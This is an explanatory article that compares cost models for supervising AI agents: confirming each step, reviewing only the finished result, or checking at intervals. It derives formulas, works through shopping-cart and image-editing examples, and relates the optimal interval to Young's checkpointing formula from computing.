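# Confirming each step or reviewing at the end: cost models for supervising AI agents

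## What is the choice between confirming each step and reviewing at the end?

An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as clicks, commands or file edits, without a person directing each one. The user still has to decide when to check the work. They can check every step before the agent goes on, which is called per-step confirmation, or check only the finished result, which is called end-of-task review. A checkpoint is any point where the agent stops for a check, and a user can also choose a few checkpoints between these two extremes. Each check takes time, but so does a mistake found late, because someone has to find it and the agent has to redo part of the work. Cost models of supervision add up these times and compare the totals.

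Suppose an agent has to add eight items from a list to an online shopping cart, one per step. The third item is out of stock, and the agent fails to replace it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses an error of this kind in an eight-step shopping task and presents the fullest model so far of the choice between confirming each step and reviewing at the end.

A user who confirms each step checks the cart after each of the first three items, sees the gap at the third, names a substitute, checks again, and then checks the other five items as they arrive. A user who reviews at the end gets a finished cart that does not match the list. They go back through the record from step one, find the problem at step three, name the same substitute, and wait while the agent reruns steps three to eight. For a shopping cart, this rerun looks wasteful, since items four to eight may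 be fine. It makes more sense when the steps depend on one another, as they do if the whole cart has to stay under a budget.

Five symbols are enough to write this down.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N* | Task length: the number of steps |
| *p* | Per-step accuracy: the chance that the agent does a step correctly, given that all earlier steps are correct |
| *c* | Confirmation time: the user's time to decide at a checkpoint whether the work so far is correct |
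| *d* | Diagnosis time: the user's time to inspect one past step when searching for the first error |
| *w* | Step time: the time the agent takes to run or rerun one step, while the user may be waiting |

If nothing goes wrong, per-step confirmation adds 8*c* and end-of-task review adds *c* to the 8*w* that the agent needs either way. If step three fails and the first repair works, per-step confirmation adds 9*c* + *w* and end-of-task review adds 2*c* + 3*d* + 6*w*. Per-step confirmation therefore always requires seven more checks, but saves three inspections and five reruns only when there is an error. Zhou and colleagues point out that the time it takes to word the correction doesn't affect the comparison, because the user has to give it no matter when the error surfaces.

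### How errors compound

The chance of an error depends on *p*, the probability that the agent gets a step right, and *N*, the number of steps. If one wrong step spoils all later ones, the task succeeds only when every step is right, which has probability *p*^*N*. An agent that gets nine steps in ten right will complete a ten-step task about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Zhou and colleagues set *p* at 0.875 for their shopping task, which gives a 0.34 probability of success over eight steps, so roughly two carts in three would need repair.

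Solving the same formula for length shows that a small gain in accuracy allows many more steps before success falls to a given rate. The success rate falls to *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a rate of one half, that is about 7 steps at an accuracy of 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived that expression on the stated assumptions that steps succeed or fail independently, accuracy stays constant through the task, and the agent never corrects itself. They then tested how constant accuracy is by giving language models a dictionary that paired words with integers and asking for a running sum, one word per turn, so that failures could not come from poor planning or missing knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best model tested, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no errors fell below 50%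 within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in a model's history, its later accuracy fell further, though models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

The second finding does not affect *p*^*N*, because *p* is the chance of a correct step after a clean history. It still matters to the user, who may find that one error has become several by the end. In the same experiment, however, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even when the whole history was correct. For such models, *p*^*N* calculated with a constant *p* from short tasks overestimates the chance of completing a long task without error.

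Other evidence points the opposite way. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software subtasks. Multiplying the success rates on single subtasks predicted that the models would pass 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains. They passed 74.4%, after the researchers had excluded two groups of tasks containing many chains that no model passed. The researchers suggest two reasons for the gap. A model that handles the early parts of a task tends to handle the later parts too, so failures cluster in some runs. The grading also covers only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depends on, so some earlier mistakes don't affect the grade. The second reason implies that *N* should include only the steps whose failure would spoil the result, and that a raw count of actions may be far too high.

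Self-correction can change the estimate even more. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call *p*^*N* only a baseline. In their example, an agent with an accuracy of 0.97 per step has about a 0.05 chance of an entirely clean run over 100 steps. If at each step the agent also has a one-in-four chance of noticing and repairing a faulty state, and the fault has a one-in-twenty chance of becoming fatal, the chance of ending clean rises to about 0.6. Real agents may not recover that readily. The team used a language model to examine 95 failed runs and found that the error typically entered 18% of the way in. In 72% of the runs, the record held evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes in time, but it does show that a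 missed mistake can remain in the work for most of a run.

### What people do when they find the result is wrong

The sequence of costs in the cart example (check, search, correct, rerun) comes from a study that Zhou and colleagues ran before building their model. Eight participants each worked through five tasks with commercial agents. Manus handled travel planning and a grocery cart, ChatGPT Agent handled invoices and image editing, and Browser Use played the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task, to get used to the agent, and checked the other four tasks only at the end. They thought aloud as they worked, and afterward the researchers interviewed them about how often they would have liked to check.

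The researchers named the pattern Confirmation-Diagnosis-Correction-Redo. The user first compares the final screenshot with what they wanted. If it looks wrong, they skim the whole history for an overview, then return to the beginning and check each description against its screenshot in order until they find the faulty step. They tell the agent how to fix it, then wait while the agent replans and runs everything from that step onward. All 40 trials reached confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

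Reading forward was necessary because many of the errors were silent, so people could find them only by looking. The most common kind was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one travel task, the activity list said July 4 but the screenshot showed July 9. In the grocery task, items the agent reported adding were missing from the cart.

Not everyone followed the pattern. In five trials participants did not identify an error that was there. Two of these concerned hotels, where the agent had picked a somewhat dearer one with better transport and it was hard to say whether that was a mistake at all. The other three came from Overcooked: participants saw that the outcome was off and searched, but missed the original error because the agent had carried on and they expected it to put things right by itself. Two experienced Overcooked players skipped most of the record and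 jumped to the telling moments. And in two of the invoice trials people downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed it themselves, since the errors were minor. (The counts do not quite reconcile. If three trials entered diagnosis and never located the first error, at most 32 of the 35 can have ended in a correction of the right step. Perhaps someone corrected the wrong one.)

From these observations the researchers took four assumptions for their model:

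1. The output is clearly either correct or incorrect.
2. The user does not know the task well, and so reviews from the beginning.
3. Errors propagate, and left alone they affect later actions.
4. Once the user has verified a step, all earlier steps count as correct and any later search starts from there.

Among the exceptions, the hotels violate the first assumption, the expert players the second, and the invoices the third. The fourth assumption matters most because it treats a user's approval as infallible, which the study itself gives some reason to doubt.

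With eight participants, the study makes the order of the stages believable, at least for newcomers to a task who have screenshots to look through, but it can't establish how common each exception is. It also can't show when people would choose to check, because the researchers fixed the timing. The interviews give some indication. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, and one said that if every step needed checking, they would rather do the job themselves. These answers support an approach between the two, which the same team later tested with 48 people.

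### Approving an action and checking its result

In a model like this one, per-step confirmation means looking at a step the agent has already taken. Many products that stop the agent instead ask permission for a step it is about to take. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let a user always allow an action, require approval for it, or block it, so that an agent can read a calendar freely but has to ask before it sends an invitation. Amazon's Bedrock Agents has a similar feature for confirming proposed actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A user can also approve a whole plan before anything runs, as in the Plan Mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

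Approving a step beforehand and checking its result afterward catch different mistakes. If the travel agent had asked, "Click July 4?", the user would have said yes, and the agent would still have selected July 9. The user could catch that error only by looking at the result. By contrast, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message comes too late to be consent. They add that a step that only reads information may need no interruption at all. When the user refuses a proposed step, nothing has to be rerun. But approval does not establish that the agent then carried out the step correctly, so an approved step cannot serve as the verified starting point that the fourth assumption requires.

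People also seem to treat approving an agent's actions and reviewing its code as separate jobs. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. These are self-reports, and the researchers did not intend the sample to be representative. Careful code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

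Asking before every action is becoming less common. In August 2026, Claude Code began sending actions to an automated check by default on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives one reason for the change as users having approved 97% of the approval prompts. Users on those settings may see few approval requests, but they still have to decide when to review the work.

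### An earlier rule for a single decision

The idea of weighing an interruption against a mistake is older than these agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a program that read the user's open email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could open the calendar, ask first, or do nothing, and it chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

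Let *g* be the estimated probability that the user wants the action, *B* what the user gains from a wanted action, and *L* what the user loses from an unwanted one, with *B* and *L* both measured against doing nothing. Acting is better than doing nothing when *gB* is greater than (1 − *g*)*L*, or when *g* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *B*). If an unwanted calendar window is three times as bad as a wanted one is good, the program should open the window only when it is more than 75% sure the user wants it. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating on other work, because *L* is then larger.

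Asking usually gains less than a correct action and loses less than a wrong one, so it tends to be the best choice when the program is moderately sure the user wants the service. Suppose *B* is 1, *L* is 3, and a question is worth 0.8 when the user wants the service and −0.2 when they do not. The program should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants the service is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and about 0.93, and act when it is higher.

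Horvitz's rule applies to one decision at a time. That was enough for LookOut, because a wrong guess about one message did not affect the next. With the shopping cart, the value of each check depends on when the others happen. For example, the value of checking after the third item depends on how many items the agent has added since the last check and when the next check will come, because these determine how far back the user might have to search for a mistake and how much the agent might have to redo.

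## When does confirming every step cost less than reviewing only the end?

With no checkpoints in between, the choice depends on how much the agent has to redo when the user finds a mistake. Zhou and colleagues assume that the agent goes back to the first wrong step and reruns everything from there. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) assume instead that the agent starts again from the beginning after a failed attempt.

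Computer scientists draw much the same distinction for jobs interrupted by a crash. Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues (2007), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over*, call the two responses RESUME and RESTART. One of their examples of a restart is a dropped customer-service call, after which the caller reaches someone new and has to explain everything again.

### Going back to the first error

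Zhou and colleagues calculate the expected time remaining after each verified step as the sum of the time for the next check, the time remaining if the work is correct, and a third term for the case where it is wrong. For the third term, they multiply the probability that each step is the first wrong one by the time needed to search up to it, rerun from it, and finish the task from the last correct step, then add the results.

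This is a recursion, because the remaining time at one step depends on the remaining time at others, and the paper solves it by computer. When all steps are alike and the user either confirms every step or reviews only the end, the recursion reduces to one formula for each policy. Both formulas are derived here and do not appear in the paper.

Both leave out the first run of the task and the time the user spends writing corrections, which are the same under either policy. Starting from correct work, the agent needs an average of 1/*p* attempts to get a step right, so it fails an average of *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p* times per step and *Nr* times per task, whether the user notices each failure at once or only at the end.

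For per-step confirmation, let *V* be the expected cost of getting one step approved. The user checks the step. With probability 1 − *p* it is wrong, in which case the user inspects it, the agent reruns it, and they are back where they started:

*V* = *c* + (1 − *p*)(*d* + *w* + *V*)

Solving for *V* and multiplying by the number of steps gives the cost of per-step confirmation:

*N*[*c* + (1 − *p*)(*d* + *w*)] / *p*

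Including the search cost *d* in this formula is slightly odd, because a user who has just checked a single step and found it wrong has nothing left to search for. The shopping cart example omitted this cost. This formula keeps it because the recursion includes it, but it makes little difference to the results.

The cost of end-of-task review has three parts:

*c*(1 + *Nr*) + *w* · *r* · *N*(*N* + 1)/2 + *d*[(*N* − 1) − (*p* + *p*^2 + … + *p*^(*N*−1)) + *Nr*]

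The first part is for checks. The user checks the finished task once, and again after each of the *Nr* corrections.

The second is for rework. An error at step *m* makes the agent rerun *N* − *m* + 1 steps. Each step fails *r* times on average, so the agent reruns an average of *r*(*N* + (*N* − 1) + … + 1) = *rN*(*N* + 1)/2 steps. Rework grows roughly with the square of the task length because a task twice as long has twice as many errors, and each error makes the agent rerun about twice as many steps.

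The third part is for diagnosis. The user never searches behind a step they have already verified, so the search only moves forward through the record. They inspect every step up to the last one that ever fails, and for each error after the first, they also reinspect the step they last corrected. The position of the last failure averages *N* − (*p* + … + *p*^*N*), counting a run without errors as zero, and the repeat inspections average *Nr* − (1 − *p*^*N*). Adding the two gives the bracket in the formula. Diagnosis therefore grows roughly in proportion to *N*, and in a long task it is small compared with rework.

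### A 16-step example

For a simulated image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues use 16 steps, an accuracy of 0.91, 10 seconds for a check, 3 seconds for an inspection and 10 seconds for the agent to run a step. With these values, the formulas give these average costs in seconds, rounded to one decimal place.

| | Per-step confirmation | End-of-task review |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 175.8 | 25.8 |
| Diagnosis | 4.7 | 26.8 |
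| Rework | 15.8 | 134.5 |
| Total | 196.4 | 187.1 |

Reviewing only at the end takes about nine seconds less than confirming every step, which is close to a tie. With step-by-step confirmation, nearly all of the time is spent by the user on checking, while with end-of-task review, most of it is spent by the agent on rerunning steps.

Subtracting one formula from the other gives a simpler rule. End-of-task review is cheaper when

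*c* > *r* · *w* · *N*/2 + *d*(1 − *A*)

where *A* is the average of *p*, *p*^2, …, *p*^(*N*−1). The right-hand side is the rework and diagnosis that each of the *N* − 1 extra checks in per-step confirmation saves on average. In the example it comes to 7.9 + 1.5, or about 9.4 seconds. A check takes 10 seconds, so it costs slightly more than it saves.

The next table changes one value at a time and keeps the others as they were. Costs are in seconds.

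| Change | Per-step confirmation | End-of-task review | Where the order flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 5 | 108 | 174 | *c* ≈ 9.4 |
| *c* = 20 | 372 | 213 | |
| *p* = 0.85 | 225 | 316 | *p* ≈ 0.904 |
| *p* = 0.99 | 164 | 29 | |
| *N* = 8 | 98 | 62 | between *N* = 17 and *N* = 18 |
| *N* = 32 | 393 | 638 | |

Confirming every step costs less than reviewing only the end when checks are quick, the agent is unreliable or the task is long. The agent's accuracy has the largest effect. When Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.60 to 0.99 on this task, their solver placed a check at nearly every step up to 0.70 and only one, at the end, at 0.99. At 0.99 there is little to repair, but confirming every step still takes at least 16 checks and costs more than five times as much as reviewing only the end. Between 0.70 and 0.99, a few intermediate checks can cost less than either approach.

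The same rule applies to the eight-step shopping cart, where accuracy is 0.875. Zhou and colleagues put the agent's time at 20 seconds per step. If an inspection again takes 3 seconds, confirming each item takes less time than reviewing only at the end as long as a check takes less than about 12.6 seconds. A user could well check a cart for one new item that quickly.

### What the averages leave out

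An average of 187 seconds covers very different runs. In the 16-step example, the agent makes no mistake 22% of the time. End-of-task review then takes a single 10-second check, while per-step confirmation takes 160 seconds. If the agent makes exactly one mistake, per-step confirmation takes 183 seconds wherever the mistake falls. End-of-task review takes the same 183 seconds if the mistake is in the first step, and less if it comes later. Runs with no mistake or exactly one make up 54% of the total.

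In this example, end-of-task review takes longer than per-step confirmation only if the agent makes at least two mistakes, but then it can take much longer. If the agent fails at step one and, after the correction, at step two, end-of-task review takes 349 seconds and per-step confirmation takes 206. A user who cares about the typical run has a better reason to wait until the end than the averages suggest. Someone with a deadline may prefer per-step confirmation even where it takes a little longer on average, because its time varies less.

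The example also assumes that a check takes the same time under both policies, which is questionable. Zhou and colleagues describe confirmation as comparing a screenshot with the sequence of actions that led to it, and at the end of the task that sequence is 16 actions long. If checking a single step still took 10 seconds but the final check took more than 13.6, confirming every step would take less time overall. It would be surprising if checking 16 actions took only about a third longer than checking one.

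The other assumption is that correcting the agent doesn't make it more likely to get the step right. The paper allows the probabilities to change after a correction, but the formulas above keep *p* fixed. If every correction worked on the first try, 1 − *p* would replace *r* in the rule, and the break-even time for a check would fall from 9.4 to 8.7 seconds. That would favor end-of-task review, but not by much when the agent is already fairly accurate.

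### Starting the whole attempt again

Demirer and colleagues, who are economists, ask more broadly which steps of a workflow a firm should give to AI. A worker can do a step by hand, or have an AI do it and check the output. The firm can also let the AI do several consecutive steps while the worker checks only the last one, an arrangement they call an AI chain. For example, an AI might fetch data, analyze it and draft a report, and a data scientist would read only the report.

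If the output of the chain is wrong, the worker has the AI rerun the whole chain until the output is right, without looking for the faulty step. The worker's expected time on a chain is the time needed to prompt the AI and check the last step once, divided by the product of the accuracies of all the steps. The paper treats the AI's running time as free, citing flat-fee subscriptions.

Suppose now that all *N* steps are alike, and let *c* stand for the worker's time per attempt, prompting included. A chain over the whole task is end-of-task review and costs *c*/*p*^*N*. Checking each step separately costs *c*/*p* per step, or *Nc*/*p* in total. End-of-task review is therefore cheaper exactly when 1/*p*^*N* is less than *N*/*p*, which simplifies to

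*N* · *p*^(*N*−1) > 1

The cost of a check doesn't affect which policy costs less, because a slower check raises the cost of both in the same proportion. Only per-step accuracy and the number of steps matter. End-of-task review costs less when accuracy is above 0.50 for two steps, 0.77 for ten and 0.955 for a hundred.

These thresholds are surprisingly low. An agent with an accuracy of 0.77 completes a ten-step task without error less than 8% of the time, so a user who reviews only the end will reject about a dozen finished attempts, on average, before accepting one. By the formula, this is no worse than per-step confirmation because both take about 13 checks. With a hundred steps at the threshold, both policies take about 105 checks, but the agent runs some 10,500 steps under end-of-task review and only 105 under per-step confirmation. At ten seconds per step, that is 29 hours against 17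 minutes. Comparing the policies by number of checks makes sense only if the user can do something else while the agent runs.

The steps in the paper are usually not alike, and this leads to its most interesting result. In a three-step example, the costs are in units of the worker's time:

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, prompted and checked | AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
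| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.9 |

When the steps are considered one at a time, the first two cost less by hand, and only the third should go to the AI, for a total of 35.4 units. The difference is clearest for the second step, which costs 6 units by hand and 3.5/0.3, or 11.7, with AI. But a chain over all three steps costs 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units, even though the AI gets the second step wrong 70% of the time and a person could do that step for about half the cost.

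This happens because the first step is costly for a person but easy for the AI. To give that step to the AI without the 25-unit cost of checking it, the worker has to put it in a chain that ends at a later step with a lower checking cost. The best such chain runs through the second step to the third. Doing the first step by hand and chaining only the other two would cost 39.8 units in total, more than using no chain. Demirer and colleagues prove more generally that, however much better a person is at a given step, the step could have neighbors that make leaving it to the AI the cheapest option.

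The chain succeeds about once in four attempts, so the agent runs nearly 12 steps on average, compared with about one if it does only the third step. Waiting more than about 1.9 units of time for each of those steps would erase the worker's saving. The example also assumes that the worker can tell from the third step alone, in 4 units of time, whether the first two are right. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking could take longer as the chain grows, but reply that extending it still saves time if the extra checking takes less time than the added step would on its own. That reply is fair for a report whose figures are visibly wrong when the analysis is wrong, but less so for one that reads well either way.

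The paper also compares its predictions with data on occupations and documented business processes. Steps done by AI are next to each other far more often than chance would produce, and similar steps are more likely to be done by AI when their neighbors are too. Chaining predicts both patterns, but the data do not include checking time, so they support the general idea of chains more than the cost formula.

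### Why the two models can disagree

For 16 steps, confirming each step takes less time than reviewing at the end if the agent's accuracy is below 0.83 under the chaining formula, or below 0.904 under the first-error model with the timings above. The two models therefore give opposite advice for an agent with an accuracy of 0.85. Under the first-error model, per-step confirmation takes 225 seconds and end-of-task review takes 316. Under the chaining formula, with the same 10-second check, per-step confirmation takes 188 seconds and end-of-task review takes 135.

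The models differ both in how much work the agent repeats and in whether its time counts. To separate the two, it helps to have a formula that repeats the whole attempt and also charges for agent time. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, provide one in a study of what it costs to run AI agents. They consider an agent that checks its work every *k* steps and, if the check fails, repeats all *k*. The expected cost, measured in agent steps, is

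(*N*/*k*) · (*k* + *v*) · *p*^(−*k*)

where *v* is the cost of a check relative to one step. Setting *k* = 1 gives per-step confirmation, and setting *k* = *N* gives end-of-task review. The checker in their paper is a program or a model, but a user's check fits the same formula if *v* is *c*/*w*.

The table below gives the results for the 16-step example at an accuracy of 0.91. As before, times are in seconds and exclude the first run. The second row uses the first-error model with *w* set to zero.

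| What the agent repeats | Agent time | Per-step confirmation | End-of-task review |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first error | Counted | 196 | 187 |
| From the first error | Free | 181 | 53 |
| The whole attempt | Free | 176 | 45 |
| The whole attempt | Counted | 192 | 609 |

Per-step confirmation takes about the same time in every row because it never requires repeating more than one step. End-of-task review ranges from 45 to 609 seconds. If agent time isn't counted, end-of-task review takes less than a third as much time as per-step confirmation under either kind of rework. Which policy takes less time depends on the kind of rework if agent time is counted.

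The formula of Zhao and colleagues also yields the chaining threshold, *N* · *p*^(*N*−1) > 1, as a limiting case. When the agent repeats the whole attempt, end-of-task review costs less if *p*^(*N*−1) is greater than (*N* + *v*)/(*N*(1 + *v*)). As checks become very expensive relative to agent steps, the right-hand side approaches 1/*N*, which gives the threshold. When a check costs the same as one step, as in the example, end-of-task review over 16 steps needs an accuracy of 0.96, compared with 0.83 under the chaining threshold.

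Task length affects the two models differently. If agent time is free and the agent goes back only to the first error, per-step confirmation never costs less, however long the task, provided that a check takes at least as long as an inspection. The rule above then reduces to *c* > *d*(1 − *A*), which always holds because 1 − *A* is less than one. If the agent starts from the beginning, per-step confirmation eventually costs less even with free agent time, because an attempt without errors becomes so unlikely as the task gets longer. At an accuracy of 0.91, this happens at 41 steps.

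Asmussen and colleagues give the general reason. If each attempt fails with probability *G*, the expected number of restarts is *G*/(1 − *G*). For an *N*-step task with per-step accuracy *p*, this is (1 − *p*^*N*)/*p*^*N*, which grows exponentially with *N*. At an accuracy of 0.91, a task needs about 3.5 restarts for 16 steps, 19 for 32 and more than 12,000 for 100. At 10 seconds per check, a user who reviews only the end of the 100-step task would spend 35 hours on checks alone. Under the first-error model, end-of-task review of the same 100 steps takes 90 minutes, including rework. That is still far more than the 20 minutes for per-step confirmation, but a user might accept it.

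Restarting wastes even more time when task lengths vary. If task lengths follow an exponential distribution and failures arrive at a constant rate, the expected total time is infinite once the average task lasts at least as long as the average gap between failures. A small share of very long tasks is enough to cause this. Asmussen and colleagues assume that crashes are noticed immediately. If an error goes unnoticed, the work done in the rest of that attempt is wasted too.

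After a few failures, most users would look for the problem rather than restart a 100-step task 12,000 times. They would then be following the first-error model instead of the chaining model. Restarting makes most sense for short tasks whose intermediate steps are hard to inspect or reuse, such as generating a single image. The first-error model fits better for a cart or a set of file edits, where the work before the mistake is still there.

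An experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some support to the formula for repeating whole attempts. They had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carry out chains of 16 arithmetic steps with an error rate of about 4.9% per step, and an error-free program checked the results. They forecast that the whole chain would have to run 2.23 times on average, and it ran 2.08 times. For single steps, they forecast an average of 1.051 runs and observed 1.049. The forecasts were fairly accurate even though the error rate varied sharply along the chain, which the formula ignores.

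Given those measured attempts, which method has the lower total depends on how many agent steps a check counts as. If a check counts as one step, per-step confirmation totals 33.6 steps and end-of-task review 35.4, this time with the first run included. If a check counts as four steps, the totals are 83.9 and 41.7.

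## If steps are alike, how many should run between checks?

In the 16-step image-editing example, confirming every step takes 196 seconds on average and reviewing only at the end takes 187. Checking after every fourth step takes 106.

The formula for end-of-task review also gives this figure. Since the user never rechecks steps before a passed check, four steps between two checks take as much time as a separate four-step task reviewed at its end. Each such stretch takes 26.6 seconds, and the task contains four of them. The same method gives the other rows below, in seconds.

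| Steps between checks | Checks | Diagnosis | Rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175.8 | 4.7 | 15.8 | 196.4 |
| 2 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 23.7 | 126.5 |
| 4 | 55.8 | 10.8 | 39.6 | 106.2 |
| 8 | 35.8 | 17.4 | 71.2 | 124.5 |
| 16 | 25.8 | 26.8 | 134.5 | 187.1 |

Moving from one step between checks to four removes 120 seconds of checking and adds about 30 seconds of diagnosis and rework. Moving from four to sixteen removes only another 30 seconds of checking and adds 111 of the rest. (The table leaves each planned check where it was after a correction. The solver that Zhou and colleagues wrote chooses the next check afresh each time, which in this example could save 3 more seconds at most.)

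Zhou and colleagues found the same shape by simulation. For each of their three tasks, they tried policies that check each step with a fixed probability, averaging 5,000 runs per policy. The average time was high when checks were rare or frequent, and lowest in between. Their solver's schedule was only slightly faster than the best of these random policies, which used the same number of checks. So when steps are alike, the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions.

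Confirming every step or reviewing only at the end is the fastest policy only in unusual conditions. In the 16-step example, confirming every step can be fastest only if a check takes less than about 1.3 seconds, because otherwise checking every second step takes less time. Reviewing only at the end can be fastest only if a check takes more than about 73 seconds, because otherwise adding a check halfway through saves more time than it takes. In the shopping cart example, an intermediate schedule is also faster than both extremes. With a 10-second check, checking after the third, sixth and eighth items takes 90 seconds, compared with 118 for confirming each of the eight items and 136 for reviewing only at the end.

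### A rule of thumb for the interval

A short approximation shows where the best interval comes from. Let the user check every *k* steps. Each check is then spread over *k* steps, so checking costs *c*/*k* per step. Each step goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and if errors are rare, the error falls on average in the middle of its stretch. The user inspects about *k*/2 steps to find it, and the agent reruns about *k*/2 steps to repair it. The cost per step that depends on the interval is therefore roughly

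*c*/*k* + (1 − *p*)(*w* + *d*) · *k*/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

*k* ≈ √( 2*c* / ((1 − *p*)(*w* + *d*)) )

With a 10-second check, an error rate of 0.09, and 13 seconds to inspect and rerun a step, this is √(20/1.17), or 4.1 steps. The table also shows the balance at four steps, where the user spends 56 seconds on checks, and diagnosis and rework take 50 seconds.

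Because of the square root, the interval changes slowly. A check that takes four times as long only doubles it, and so does an error rate four times lower. At an accuracy of 0.99 the rule gives 12.4 steps. Sixteen steps don't divide that way, so the real choice is between one stretch of sixteen, at 29 seconds, and two of eight, at 31. That is why the solver placed a single check at the end. (At an accuracy of 0.70 the rule gives 2.3 steps, and the exact formula also prefers every second step. This is a little sparser than the check at nearly every step that Zhou and colleagues describe.)

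The rule gives the same spacing for a task of any length, so a longer task needs more checks, and its total time grows only in proportion to its length. For the 100-step task from the previous section, at the same accuracy of 0.91, per-step confirmation takes 20 minutes and end-of-task review takes 90 under the first-error model. Checking every four steps takes 11 minutes.

The rule also tolerates imprecise estimates. If the user picks an interval twice or half as long as the best one, the part of the cost that depends on the interval rises by 25%. A user who estimates the agent's error rate at four times its true value will check twice as often as necessary, which causes the same 25% increase. This tolerance is useful because few people know their agent's error rate to within a factor of two.

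### The same formula for crashing computers

Computer scientists met this problem long before there were agents to supervise. A long computation may crash, and to avoid starting from the beginning, the program saves its state from time to time. In computing, the saved state is itself called a checkpoint. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), John W. Young of the Martin Marietta Corporation asked how far apart the saves should be. His answer was

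interval = √(2 × save time × mean time between failures)

Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) rederive Young's formula in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*. Between failures, the machine saves once per interval, and each save takes a fixed time. Each failure loses half an interval of work on average, plus a fixed time for recovery. Minimizing the total lost time gives the formula. For a machine that fails once an hour, the best interval is 1.4 minutes if a save takes one second and 7.7 minutes if it takes 30 seconds.

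The rule for agents is Young's formula with the check in place of the save. If each step counts as *w* + *d* seconds, the mean time between errors is (*w* + *d*)/(1 − *p*), and the interval between checks, in seconds, is √(2 × check time × mean time between errors).

The factor of 2 arises slightly differently in the two cases. After a crash, the machine loses the work done since the last save. After an agent's mistake, the agent has to redo only the work that came after it, but the user still has to read the earlier work to find the mistake. The work before the mistake and the work after it each average half an interval.

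Young's formula assumes that failures are rare compared with saves. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, worked out what happens when they are not. His cost function adds up the time spent on computing, saving, redoing lost work and restarting, and it allows a failure to strike during a restart or several times in one stretch. For save time *δ* and mean time between failures *M*, the best interval is approximately

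√(2*δM*) · [1 + ⅓√(*δ*/2*M*) + (1/9)(*δ*/2*M*)] − *δ*

as long as *δ* is less than 2*M*. For slower saves, the interval is simply *M*. Daly proves that this keeps the total running time within 0.2% of the optimum.

He also simulated a 500-hour computation with 5-minute saves and 10-minute restarts. With one failure a day, his formula gives an interval of 117 minutes and Young's gives 120, so the correction hardly matters. With a failure every 15 minutes, his gives 9.1 minutes and Young's gives 12.2, and the first-order model no longer predicts the running time at all. The rule of thumb for agents is also less accurate when errors are frequent. At an accuracy of 0.5, it gives 1.8 steps between checks, while the exact formula favors checking every step, though the difference is small (33.0 seconds per step versus 33.8).

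Daly found that the time needed to restart after a failure does not affect the best interval between saves, because the machine spends that time after every failure, wherever the saves are. Likewise, the time needed to word a correction does not affect the best interval between checks on an agent.

Engineers still use the formula to train language models. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes a training run on 504 graphics processors, with a mean of 56.2 hours between failures and saves that took between 18 and 32 seconds. In the early phases the engineers saved about a third as often as the formula recommends, and lost work made up most of the overhead. Later they shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes, still 1.4 times the optimum. Saving and lost work then took up 1.82% of the running time, about 6% more than the 1.72% at the optimum, as expected for an interval of that length.

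A user who doesn't know the error rate can borrow another method from this field. *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that keeps adjusting the interval until the total time spent saving equals the expected time spent on rework. Someone supervising an agent could do the same with rough estimates. If checking takes more time than finding errors and redoing work, the checks are too close together.

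### When the whole stretch has to run again

An operator notices a crash at once, but a user finds an agent's silent errors only at the next check. Computers make silent errors too, for example when radiation flips a bit in memory and the program carries on with a wrong number. A save made after such an error preserves it. To prevent this, Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe verifying the state just before each save, so that every save is safe to return to.

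If the verification fails, the machine goes back to the last save and reruns everything since. It doesn't matter whether the error struck early or late in the stretch. The loss is a whole interval instead of half of one, and the factor of 2 disappears:

interval = √((check time + save time) × mean time between errors)

With the same costs and error rate, the intervals should therefore be about 30% shorter than Young's formula recommends. Saving without verifying would not help. Saxena and colleagues show that when errors take longer to detect than the usual interval, the best interval is slightly longer than the detection delay. In their example, detection takes 2 minutes, and the best interval rises from 1.4 minutes to just over 2.

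Zhao and colleagues give the exact version for agents that work in separate steps. Their cost formula, which the previous section used for the two extremes, holds for any interval *k* that divides the task evenly:

*T*(*k*) = (*N*/*k*) · (*k* + *v*) · *p*^(−*k*)

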